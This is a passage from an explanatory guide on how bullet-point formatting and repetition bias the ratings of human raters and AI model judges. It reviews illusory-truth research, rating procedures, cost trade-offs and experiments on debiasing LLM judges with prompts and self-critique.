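| 3 (test at once) | Rate truth | −0.12 | 0.15 |
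| 4 (test after two days) | Rate interest | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 4 (test after two days) | Rate truth | −0.09 | 0.17 |

Neither negative difference is significant. When students knew the fact, rating truth first kept repetition from making a falsehood more believable, even two days later. It didn't help when they didn't know the fact. Students who first rated interest believed repeated falsehoods more, even when they could pick the right answer at the end.

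The students who rated truth don't seem to have become suspicious of everything. In the third experiment, they rated the falsehoods they could recognise 2.38 on average, compared with 2.80 in the other group, but the groups' ratings of unfamiliar falsehoods were almost equal, at 3.94 and 4.01. However, Brashier and colleagues analysed only false statements, so their results don't show whether rating truth also made people doubt true ones.

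Thinking harder about a statement is not enough to prevent bias. Brashier and colleagues cite a finding by Unkelbach and Rom that repetition had more effect on people who had related the statements to their own lives than on people who had only noted where they appeared on the screen. Raters asked to summarise the descaling answer, or to say whether it would suit their own kitchen, have to think about the answer but don't have to check whether it is accurate.

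### Claims about brands that don't exist

Other experiments suggest that the task can work even when raters have no relevant knowledge. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, used claims about products from invented brands, so nobody could know whether they were true. Labels marked some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. The share labelled as advertising was 60 per cent for some participants and 20 per cent for others.

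In the first experiment, 527 people read the claims. About a minute later, they rated the repeated claims as truer than new ones, regardless of how much advertising they had seen. In the second, 519 people rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and afterwards they rated repeated and new claims as about equally true. The share of advertising again made no difference. The experiments did not randomly assign people to the two tasks, but a difference between the samples is unlikely to explain such a clear result.

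Bell and colleagues think people may remember whether they judged a claim true or false and rely on that judgment when they see the claim again. In the second experiment, people rated advertising claims slightly lower than other repeated claims at the test, as they had when they first saw them. In the first experiment, where people had not judged the claims before the test, the labels had no significant effect.

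If the explanation is right, the benefit should fade as people forget their verdicts. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no effect of repetition ten minutes after people had judged the statements' truth, but the effect returned after a week.

The students in the third experiment by Brashier and colleagues took the test immediately, so this doesn't explain why they still believed repeated falsehoods more when they lacked the knowledge. They had judged 100 statements rather than 60, so they may have remembered fewer of their judgments. The materials and samples also differed, and no experiment has settled the question. Calvillo and Smelter (2020, *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*) found that judging accuracy first reduced the effect of repetition for news headlines. Ye and colleagues recommend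 encouraging people to evaluate truth early.

A rater usually sees the descaling answer only once, so they have no earlier verdict to remember. But if they write down a verdict on each step, they can use those verdicts when giving the overall score. Otherwise they may have little more than a general impression, which the layout can influence.

### Turning statements into questions

Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, tested a smaller change. They presented the information as a question instead of asking for a judgment at the first reading. Some people read "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", and others read "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" Few people were likely to know the answers.

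In the first experiment, with 100 participants, repetition raised belief in statements by 0.87 standard deviations. The increase for questions was 0.24 and not significant. But with 48 people reading questions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.53, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

In the second experiment, with 325 participants, the effect of repetition on belief was smaller for questions (0.31) than for statements (1.04), and this time both effects were significant. The effect did not differ significantly between participants who saw questions throughout and those who read questions in the first phase but judged statements at the test. The benefit therefore seems to come from how people first read the information. In both experiments, questions lowered belief in repeated sentences and hardly changed belief in new ones.

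In the third experiment, 235 people saw a mixture of questions and statements. The reported effects were 0.16 for questions and 0.31 for statements, or about 0.23 and 0.44 using the same formula as the earlier figures. Questions still helped, but the effect for statements was also much smaller than before. Reading some questions may have made people more doubtful of everything, although they also had longer to read each sentence.

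Mattavelli and colleagues argue that questions can't have worked by prompting people to use what they knew, because people knew so little. They suggest that a question may bring other answers to mind, such as Australia instead of Bolivia. Repetition also made people more certain of their judgments, but this effect was smaller for questions than for statements. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

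For a rating team, rephrasing claims as questions is an easy addition to an accuracy task. For example, "The descaler needs fifteen minutes to work" becomes "Does the descaler need fifteen minutes to work?" A rater who reads the question may at least wonder whether it needs thirty instead.

### Paying for correct answers

If raters favour bullets because they aren't trying very hard, a bonus for accuracy might fix this. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, gave this idea a fairly demanding test. They recruited 321 people on a university campus in Cologne and had them read 60 statements, then judge those and 60 new ones as true or false. One group gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, so they could earn up to 12 euros on top of a basic payment of 4 euros. A second group had half as much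 at stake, and a third received only the basic payment.

The people who could earn a bonus tried harder, taking about 4.3 seconds per judgment compared with 3.8 seconds in the unpaid group. But they gave correct answers no more often, and repetition still raised their share of "true" answers by 12.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 without a bonus. In one unplanned test, this difference was just statistically significant (p = .048), which is odd because a gap of 1.3 points is far too small for that given how much the participants varied. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect.

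Smaller bonuses did no better. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports two experiments by Nadia Brashier and David Rand, with more than 1,100 online workers in total. Participants could win a dollar if a randomly chosen answer of theirs was correct. In the first experiment they heard about the bonus once, and in the second they saw a reminder with every statement. Neither version reduced the effect of repetition, even among people who did well on a test of analytical thinking.

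Speckmann and Unkelbach attribute the failure to how people use the extra effort. Their participants had no reason to doubt that ease was a good sign of truth, so wanting the money gave them no reason to stop relying on it. Similarly, a rater who can earn a bonus may read the bulleted descaling answer twice, find it clear both times, and give it a high mark for correctness with more confidence than before.

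Lack of knowledge probably also contributed, since trying harder to remember doesn't help people who never knew the answer. Even in the best-paid group, people got only 52 per cent of the answers right, where guessing would give 50. Timing may also have mattered, because people knew before reading the statements that they could earn extra money but learned how only afterwards. Speckmann and Unkelbach suggest that giving fuller details at the start might have worked better.

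Raters' pay still matters. Paying a fixed sum per answer rewards raters for skipping the checks, so a team should pay for the time that checking takes. Any bonus should depend on how accurately raters judge answers that the team already knows to be right or wrong, with errors spread evenly over bulleted and plain versions. A bonus for agreeing with other raters could make the bias worse, because if most raters favour bullets, the easiest way to earn it is to favour them too.

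### Listing and checking the claims

These experiments tested the effects of repetition, not layout. Just asking raters whether an answer is correct is unlikely to stop layout from influencing them, because colour contrast swayed Reber and Schwarz's participants even while they were judging truth. The most promising way to apply the findings is to have raters check the content piece by piece before they give an overall score. The following wording is untested.

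> Before you open the answer, note what a correct answer must include. Then turn each thing the answer tells the user to do or believe into a question. Answer each question "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and note how you know. Check whether any step is missing or in the wrong place. Only then decide whether the answer as a whole is correct.

For the descaling answer, part of a completed form might look like this.

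| Question | Verdict | How the rater knows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user need to empty the tank first? | Yes | Own experience |
| Does the descaler need fifteen minutes to work? | Yes | Descaler's packet |
| Does the user need to rinse the tank before adding the descaler? | No | Machine's manual |
| Is any step missing or in the wrong place? | Yes, the rinse should come after descaling | Machine's manual |

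Without the last question, a rater might miss the serious error. An unnecessary rinse does no harm, so a rater who checks the steps one at a time could approve them all, and the user could end up with descaler in the coffee. Noting the requirements before opening the answer also helps, because a missing step is hard to notice in a list that looks complete.

The "can't tell" option is for raters who lack the knowledge to check a step. If they have to choose between "yes" and "no", they may well judge the step by how easily it reads. The team can then give those raters a source or pass the question to someone else, but it should not assume that a source will work as well as knowledge. Brashier and colleagues excluded a participant who looked up answers, and according to The Psychologist, a British magazine, checking against reference books or the internet still needs testing in cases where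 people lack knowledge. A source can also be wrong, and a well-formatted website may persuade raters for the same reason a well-formatted answer does.

Bullets can also affect how raters check accuracy. They separate the answer's six instructions, whereas in the plain paragraph the rater has to pick them out. If raters list six claims for the bulleted version and only four for the plain one, they will miss any errors in the two they left out, and the plain version will get better marks than it deserves. The team should count the claims that raters list for each half of a matched pair. If the counts differ, the team can prepare one list for both versions, provided someone has checked that the list is complete.

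The written verdicts also help the team locate any remaining bias. If raters reach the same verdicts on both versions but still give the bulleted one a higher overall mark, the layout is affecting how they turn verdicts into a mark. The team can then calculate the mark from the verdicts with a fixed rule, such as counting the answer as incorrect if it contains any error that would spoil the coffee. If the verdicts themselves favour the bulleted version, a fixed rule would preserve the bias, and raters need better sources or more knowledge.

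### When checking is worth the time

Checking accuracy takes time. Participants in Brashier and colleagues' study took about 38 per cent longer per statement to rate truth than to rate interest, even though they were only searching their memories. A rater who has to find the manual for a coffee machine will need far longer. Brashier and colleagues recommend careful checking mainly for high-stakes judgments.

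The choice is between a few careful ratings and many quick ones. Errors that differ at random from rater to rater shrink when the team averages more ratings, but a shared preference for bullets does not. If *b* is the shared bias, *s* is the standard deviation of individual marks and *n* is the number of ratings per answer, the typical error of the average mark is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose that bullets add ten marks out of 100 in a quick rating and five after an accuracy check, that individual marks have a standard deviation of 15 either way, and that checking triples the time per rating. With time for three quick ratings of an answer or one careful one, the typical error is about 13 marks for the quick ratings and 16 for the careful one, so the quick ratings are better. With time for thirty quick ratings or ten careful ones, the error is about 10 marks for the quick ratings and 7 for the careful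 ones. On these figures, checking is worthwhile once the team has time for more than two careful ratings per answer. Careful raters probably also agree with each other more, which would further favour checking.

Few teams collect ten ratings of one answer, but a reward model learns from many answers. Random errors in individual ratings tend to cancel out over thousands of them, while a consistent bias toward bullet points stays in the data. A team training a reward model therefore has more reason to pay for checks than one that needs a rough rating of a single answer. It could limit the checks to the kinds of answer that have shown a large bias score.

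Before adopting the procedure, the team should test whether checking the claims helps more than just spending extra time on them. A random half of the raters can list and check the claims, while the other half list them and rate how interesting each one is, as in Brashier and colleagues' experiments. If both groups end up with the same bias score, checking has added nothing to the effect of reading more slowly. The team should also look at the quality score, because raters who actually check the content should get better at choosing the answer that tells the user to rinse the tank after descaling. If they do, the procedure could be worth keeping even if their bias score hardly changes.

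## Using raters with more knowledge

A rater can mark a descaling step as wrong only if they know, or can find out, that it is wrong. In two experiments by Brashier and colleagues, judging accuracy first helped only people who knew the facts. A team might therefore hire someone who repairs coffee machines. It could also look for cleverer raters, or train its current raters to recognise the bias.

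A rater who repairs coffee machines should certainly find more errors in answers about them. They may also be less influenced by bullet points, but this is less certain because psychologists disagree about whether people check what they know before relying on how easy a statement feels to process.

### Falsehoods that people know to be false

Researchers long assumed that the illusory truth effect occurs only when people don't know the answer. On this view, repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" should not persuade anyone who knows that the Pacific is larger. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption in two experiments with the usual exposure and test phases. Half the statements were about well-known facts and half about obscure ones. Participants rated the statements on a six-point scale in the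 first experiment and answered "true" or "false" in the second.

The study also checked each participant's knowledge, since a particular participant may not know a fact that many people know. Participants saw the true and false versions of each statement and chose the correct one. Repetition raised belief even in falsehoods that contradicted what participants knew.

The knowledge check came after the main task, so reading the statements could have changed people's answers to it. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Even for Known Falsehoods*, measured knowledge first and still found the effect.

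### Two models of the same answer

Fazio and colleagues then asked how knowledge and ease combine, using multinomial models like the one Calio fitted to his warning data. In one model, as in Calio's, people rely on ease first and use their knowledge only if ease hasn't decided their answer. In the other, people check their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they don't find an answer.

Suppose that repetition creates enough ease to settle the matter 20 per cent of the time, that people can recall the relevant fact 90 per cent of the time, and that they otherwise guess "true" half the time. For a repeated false statement, the two models look like this:

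Suppose a rater is judging a false statement, and the ease of reading it can decide the answer before the rater tries to recall the fact. Ease decides 20% of the time, and the rater then answers "true". In the other 80% of cases, the rater has a 90% chance of recalling the fact and answering "false", and otherwise guesses "true" or "false" with equal probability. Overall, the rater answers "true" 24% of the time. If ease still decides equally often, a rater with more knowledge could reduce that error rate only to 20%, because knowledge doesn't affect the answer when ease decides.

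KNOWLEDGE FIRST
├─ recalls the fact (0.9) ─────────── "false"
└─ does not recall it (0.1)
   ├─ ease decides (0.2) ──────────── "true"
   └─ ease does not decide (0.8)
      ├─ guesses (0.5) ────────────── "true"
      └─ guesses (0.5) ────────────── "false"
```

Multiplying the numbers along each branch that ends in "true" and adding the results gives how often people answer "true". With ease first, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.24. With knowledge first, it is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.06. The table also includes an obscure falsehood and a well-known truth, on the assumption that new statements have no ease from repetition.

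| Statement | People who can recall the fact | "True" when new | "True" when repeated, ease first | "True" when repeated, knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known falsehood | 90% | 5% | 24% | 6% |
| Obscure falsehood | 20% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| Well-known truth | 90% | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The models make the same predictions for true statements, because ease and knowledge both lead to the answer "true", whichever comes first. Their predictions differ most for well-known falsehoods. Repetition raises belief in these by 19 percentage points if ease comes first, but by only one point if knowledge does. The 19-point increase is larger than the ease-first model predicts for obscure falsehoods, because people would otherwise reject more of the well-known ones.

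In 2015 the ease-first model fitted the data better. If it also applies to rating, a repairer who knows the tank needs rinsing after descaling could still approve the answer because it reads smoothly.

### The 2025 reanalysis

Ten years later, Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argued that the original comparison had put the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage. One problem was that many combinations of ease and guessing fit the data equally well. In that model, both matter only for people who lack the knowledge, and the data show only how often the two together produce the answer "true". Shechter and Klauer replaced them with a single rate for new statements and an increase for repeated ones.

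The revised model also no longer assumes that knowledge is equally easy to use on true and false statements. It allows for people using their knowledge less often on false ones. A true statement matches what is in memory, which helps bring that knowledge to mind. Someone who reads the false statement that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the night has to recall that they sleep during the day, then notice the contradiction.

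Shechter and Klauer fitted revised versions of both models to seven data sets from six papers, including both 2015 experiments. The ease-first model fitted better in a study with children, and the knowledge-first model fitted better in a study whose statements varied widely in plausibility. Overall, the models did about equally well, so the old data could not show which was better.

The 2015 experiments also used falsehoods about facts that were not very well known. A fact counted as "known" if 60 per cent of an earlier sample had answered correctly. The individual check may have overestimated knowledge too, because seeing the true version beside the false one makes the fact easier to recall. Similarly, a repairer might choose the correct order of steps when both orders are on the screen, yet miss the misplaced rinse when only the faulty answer is there.

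Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, 198 online workers rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged those and 60 new ones as true or false. A third of the statements were true, a third plausible falsehoods, and a third falsehoods that people in a pretest had found implausible. Repetition raised the number of "true" answers for all three kinds, but least for the implausible falsehoods. In standard deviations of the individual increases, the effect was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones.

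The knowledge-first model fitted these data well. The ease-first model fitted them badly, even when Shechter and Klauer allowed repetition to add less ease to implausible statements. But an absurd statement may differ from a plausible one in other ways, so in the second experiment they changed how easily people could recall the relevant fact.

In one study, 126 students in Freiburg received a hint before each statement. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Other statements came with a hint about an unrelated topic. Students were far better at telling true statements from false ones after a helpful hint, but the hints did not detectably change the effect of repetition.

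The knowledge-first model again fitted better, by a wide margin on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, but it also failed the usual test of fit (p = .001). Both models predict that repetition affects false statements more than true ones, and here it affected true statements more. The knowledge-first model was less wrong because it predicts a smaller difference, so this experiment supports it more weakly than the first did.

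The new data therefore favour the view that people consult their knowledge first. This undermines the 2015 paper's explanation but not its finding that repetition can raise belief in a statement that contradicts what people know. A likely reason is that people sometimes fail to recall the fact in time. The paper's title is too strong, since firm knowledge seems to reduce the effect.

The result with the hints is a warning for rating teams, because a fact sheet about descaling could greatly improve raters' quality score but leave their bias score unchanged.

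### Cleverer raters

Paying for raters with higher general ability seems a poor way to reduce this kind of bias. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues combined seven studies with 2,196 people in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*. They measured ability with a timed reasoning test in one study and a vocabulary test in two others. They also measured how much people rely on intuition or deliberation, partly with questionnaires and partly with puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. One study measured the need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty and a wish for firm answers.

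Repetition raised belief in every study, and none of these traits had a reliable overall relationship with the size of the effect. For ability, the data were about 21 times as likely if there was no relationship as under the alternative De keersmaecker and colleagues tested. A relationship in either direction had been plausible. Analytical people might be less affected by repetition because they question their first impression, but clever people might also remember more of what they read, which would make the effect stronger.

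A trait can seem irrelevant because the experiment measures each person's bias badly. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, examined 32 studies for this problem. They calculate reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is real, as

ρ = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Each person judges *L* repeated statements and *L* new ones. The ratio γ is the spread of people's true effects divided by the random variation in single judgments. Its median was 0.41.

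The three studies of ability used ten repeated and ten new statements per person. With the median γ, this gives a reliability of about 0.46, which would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.20. The studies had 606 participants in total, enough to detect a correlation of 0.20. A true correlation of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.07, which they could easily have missed. The shrinkage may be worse, because the median comes from studies with rating scales and these three used true-or-false answers. So a strong benefit of ability is unlikely, but a slight one is possible.

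Other studies have produced conflicting results. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe one by Stump and colleagues in which a preference for deliberation and the need for closure made a difference after ten minutes, though less after a week. They also report that older adults were less affected than younger ones by repeated falsehoods they knew to be false, but about equally affected by unfamiliar ones. We would expect this pattern if knowledge protects people and age matters because older people rely on it more.

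Noisy measurement may also explain why Calio's tests could not identify the most biased people. At the median γ, reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes about 36 repeated and 36 new statements per person, though the number may differ for formatting bias.

### People who judge content for a living

Most experiments on repetition have used students or online workers. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested content moderators, whose job of deciding whether posts break a platform's rules is much closer to rating. The moderators worked for TaskUs, a company that moderates content for technology firms, and most were in India or the Philippines.

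The first experiment tested 199 moderators during their working day. They rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, did an unrelated task, and then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5 per cent of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3 per cent of the new ones. They could tell true headlines from false ones, but repetition raised their belief in both by about the same amount.

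Lin and colleagues also tested about 2,200 members of the public in the two countries and found effects of similar size. The moderators' experience of judging content therefore did not obviously protect them, although the comparison is loose because the groups differed in other ways. In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, repetition made false headlines more believable to those who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not to those who had first rated their accuracy.

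Moderators specialise in applying rules to posts, not in medicine, so the experiments show little about how a doctor would judge the same headlines. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues did not include participants' expertise among the features it compared. Lin and colleagues also varied repetition rather than layout. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether specialists favour the neater of two equally good answers in their own field, and a rating team should test this on its own specialists.

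### Testing specialists on matched pairs

The two models give different predictions for this test. Suppose ordinary raters can check the content of 20 per cent of the matched pairs, and specialists can check 90 per cent. Raters who use their knowledge to check a pair call it a tie, since the content is the same. If raters use their knowledge first and ordinary raters have a bias score of 0.38, their score on the pairs they can't check must be 0.38 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.48. Specialists with the same bias toward bullets would have an overall score of 0.1 × 0.48, or about 0.05. If raters respond to ease of reading first, they choose by layout before using their knowledge, and the specialists would also score about 0.38.

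Two hundred pairs from each group should be enough to tell these results apart if the judgments come from a reasonable number of people.

Specialists can be worth hiring even if their bias score is no lower. The earlier table can also be applied to a faulty bulleted answer instead of a repeated falsehood, with the 20 per cent now representing the pull of the layout. People who can recall the relevant fact 20 per cent of the time accept about half of these answers under either model. People who can recall it 90 per cent of the time accept 24 per cent under the ease-first model and 6 per cent under the knowledge-first model. They make far fewer mistakes under both models, but under the ease-first model the layout causes most of the mistakes that remain.

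### Where to spend the money

Teaching raters about the bias is the cheapest of the three options, and a team can do it with every rater. The closest evidence comes from research on warnings, in which a short explanation cut the effect of repetition by about half. Those experiments don't show whether a full day's course would work better, so a team should start with a short explanation and measure the result.

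Raters with subject knowledge are worth the extra cost when a wrong rating would do harm and ordinary raters can't reliably check the answer. The coffee machine comes with a manual, so most people can check the descaling steps. But for a question about drug interactions, someone without training may not know which source applies or may misread it.

A team can save money by sending specialists only some of the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, and each rating costs £1 from an ordinary rater or £6 from a specialist. Using only specialists costs £6,000. If ordinary raters go first and mark "can't tell" on 150 answers, the team can send those to specialists, along with 50 chosen at random from the rest, for a total of £1,000 + 200 × £6, or £2,200. The random 50 are needed because a rater who has mistaken a tidy layout for a correct answer won't mark "can't tell". If specialists find many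 errors in those 50, the team needs to send more.

A few hours of a specialist's time can also improve every other rating. A repairer can list what a correct descaling answer must include and confirm which test answers contain errors. The team needs the list and the confirmed errors for its accuracy checks and its quality score, and a mistake in either would affect every rater who uses them.

Specialists should follow the same procedure as other raters. If knowledge protects raters from bias only when they recall it, a repairer rating a descaling guide should note that the guide needs a final rinse before they open it, so the formatting can't influence what they recall. They should also judge each step, since someone who has read hundreds of these guides may well skim the next one.

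Some specialists will think they don't need to have the source of the bias pointed out to them. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, by Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, reports that people expect repetition to affect judgments less than it does. The full title adds that people underestimate the effect more for themselves than for others, but that comparison did not reach its significance threshold in the first two of three experiments. The participants were not specialists, but there is no obvious reason to expect specialists to be more modest. If the team's matched pairs show that its specialists favour bullets, the team should show them the result, which will probably persuade them better than a general lecture on bias.

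## Prompting model judges to disregard formatting

Many teams use a model judge for some of their ratings because it costs far less than a person. The judge may also prefer the bulleted descaling answer, though probably for a different reason than a person would. It has learned from its training data which features of a text go with a good verdict, and bullets may be among them, perhaps because the people whose preferences shaped that data liked bullets. A note explaining where the ease of reading came from would therefore not address the cause of the judge's preference. The team can instead ask the judge to reason before giving its verdict, warn it about formatting, or have it check the verdict afterwards.

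### How much judges prefer markdown

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured this preference in five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote matched pairs of answers to 50 questions, one in markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text) and the other in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the bias scores under a basic prompt that asked only for a verdict and a reason.

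| Judge | All topics | Maths and reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

Each single-topic score comes from only 20 comparisons, but most of the judges clearly favoured markdown more in maths than in stories. Soumik suggests that this may reflect a real advantage, since headings and lists help more in a technical answer. The prompt did not restrict the verdict to correctness, so some preference for markdown was legitimate.

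To find out how far people share this bias, Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the pairs and picked the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, a bias score of about 0.13. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose markdown 53 per cent of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

The sample is tiny, and one of the two people had designed the study. The 95 per cent interval for their score runs from about −0.12 to 0.38, and they agreed with each other on just over half of the pairs. But even the top of that interval is far below the 0.94 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on these pairs. Most of the judges probably favoured markdown more than people do. Soumik collected the verdicts between April and June 2025, so a team using a newer judge should measure its preference rather than rely on these scores.

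### Reasoning before the verdict

Soumik also tried several ways of encouraging the judges to be more careful in general, without telling them to ignore formatting. Making the judge analyse both answers step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown most consistently. The bias score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Both judges still strongly preferred markdown, and either drop could be due to chance. If we treat the scores as separate samples of 100 comparisons without ties, the intervals for the drops are about −0.04 to 0.36 and −0.03 to 0.41. But the judges saw the same pairs under both prompts, so the true uncertainty may be smaller.

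A combined prompt added marks for five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and Soumik ran it in both orders. The bias score hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74), fell slightly for Llama (0.35) and rose slightly for Claude (0.73).

Yet the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58 to 69.5 per cent on 400 other comparisons, the largest gain for any judge. A judge can evidently agree with people more often while preferring markdown as much as before, so a team can't use agreement in place of a bias score. (Soumik is inconsistent about how many of the gains in agreement survive a correction for multiple tests. The abstract gives three, and other passages give two.)

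Step-by-step reasoning may also encourage other biases. GPT-4o had no real preference between an answer and a longer version padded with filler (−0.04), but it favoured the padded version when it reasoned first (0.26). *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models from the DeepSeek family favoured the later of two answers more when the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" appeared between them. These judges apparently treated the appearance of reasoning as a sign of quality. Headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" might have the same effect, though the study did not test this.

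### When the formatted answer is wrong

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether formatting can make a judge choose a wrong answer. For each of 500 maths problems, a language model converted a correct solution to plain text and an incorrect one to textbook layout, with headed steps, typeset equations and a boxed result. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45 per cent more pears than bananas. The plain solution correctly gives 490 fruits in total, while the formatted one counts only the 90 extra pears and gives 290.

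The standard prompt already included instructions to focus on correctness and avoid bias. A second prompt added a specific warning about formatting, including the line "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong." In the third method, self-critique, the model judged with the standard prompt, then checked its verdict for signs of formatting bias and used that analysis to decide again. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each judge chose the correct solution.

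| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 88.6 |

The warning did not help. It added four, three and two errors in 500, too few to distinguish from no change. Self-critique cut the errors from 12 to 8 for Claude, from 24 to 14 for gpt-oss and from 44 to 22 for Gemma. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, only Gemma's improvement is clearly more than chance, and the confidence interval for its reduction is about 1.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

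Even Gemma's improvement may have little to do with formatting. Yin and colleagues did not give the judges the same problems with both solutions in plain text, so we can't tell how many of the 44 errors the layout caused. Gemma may have made arithmetic mistakes and caught them on the second look. The standard prompt also forbade any explanation, whereas the critique required step-by-step reasoning. When Yin and colleagues had Claude look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, it chose correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, no better than with the standard prompt. The critique may have to mention formatting to help, but the difference from 98.4 per cent is only five problems.

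The experiment also can't detect overcorrection, because the plain solution was always the correct one. A judge that chose plain text every time would have scored 100 per cent.

The last column of the table is for a separate model trained to spot bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, collected biased verdicts, had a large reasoning model explain what was wrong with them, and trained a smaller model on the explanations. The smaller model analyses a judge's verdict, and the judge then reconsiders the verdict using that analysis.

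The version of the detector that Yin and colleagues used was trained on four biases, which did not include formatting. It lowered all three judges' accuracy on the formatting problems, and Claude's errors roughly doubled, from 12 to 25. The detector did much better on length, a bias it was trained on, raising Gemma's accuracy from 76.4 to 89.4 per cent on problems where the wrong solution was longer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained on formatting would probably do better too, but a team would have to collect the examples and train it.

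### Why a warning helped with fake citations

The same kind of warning worked well against what Yin and colleagues call authority bias. In this test, the wrong answers cited invented studies and the right ones cited nothing. One wrong answer claimed that a 2021 paper had documented phones dying when charged past 100 per cent. A warning that fake citations don't make an answer correct raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8 to 90.6 per cent and Gemma's from 51.0 to 74.8 per cent. Self-critique raised them only to 84.4 and 65.6 per cent.

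Claude had made 106 errors with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-critique corrected 28. In a typical failure of self-critique, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude chose an answer saying that the paper had documented a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased, since the answer described what the paper had claimed. It excused the error because the prompt asked about the judge's motive. The prompt probably made this worse by telling the model to report bias only if it had clear evidence.

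Yin and colleagues think that warning the judge in advance suits biases a team can anticipate, and that self-critique suits biases that depend on the content, among which they count formatting. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the warning about formatting had very little to correct, since Claude made only 12 errors with formatting, compared with 106 with fake citations.

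Earlier results also don't show that one method is best overall. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* compared specific warnings with an instruction to reflect on one's own bias. On pairs from a preference dataset where an invented majority supported one answer, average accuracy across five models rose from 47 to 66 per cent with warnings and to 57 per cent with reflection. On chemistry questions with the same kind of pressure, it fell from 50 to 48 per cent with warnings but rose to 58 per cent with reflection. The paper did not cover formatting, so these results mainly show that a method that helps with one task can fail with another.

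### Equal answers and visible errors

Most of Soumik's judges clearly preferred markdown when the content was the same, while the judges in Yin and colleagues' experiment nearly always rejected the formatted answer when it was wrong. The same judge can do both, because even a slight preference for formatting is enough to decide between two equally good answers but rarely outweighs a visible error.

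A simple model shows how this works. Let *d* be the advantage that the correct answer has because of its content, and *f* the advantage that the other answer has because of its formatting. If both are measured in log-odds, the judge chooses the correct answer with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − f))

On a matched pair, *d* is zero. If *f* is 2, the judge chooses the formatted version 88 per cent of the time, and the bias score is 0.76, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Formatting does the most harm when the better answer is only slightly better. If only the faulty answer is formatted and its error is slight, with *d* at 2, the judge picks the correct answer 50 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent if both are plain. If the error is glaring, with *d* at 6, the judge still picks the correct answer 98 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent if both are plain.

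The two papers also tested different judges, and only Yin and colleagues told theirs to judge correctness, which could also explain the results. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested the same judges on pairs with identical content and pairs with one wrong answer, though it used citations instead of markdown. GPT-5.5 chose the version with source labels and quoted evidence in 85.8 per cent of comparisons where the content was the same. But when one answer was wrong, GPT-5.5 and the two other commercial judges chose the correct one at least 93 per cent of the time, whichever prompt they got.

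A judge that compares descaling answers might therefore catch an instruction in the bulleted one to pour the descaler into the coffee, but it could miss the misplaced rinse, a subtler error, in a tidy list. A team that tests its judge only on glaring errors will find little formatting bias, and may then use the judge to rank close answers, where the bias is strongest.

### Prompts that are too strict

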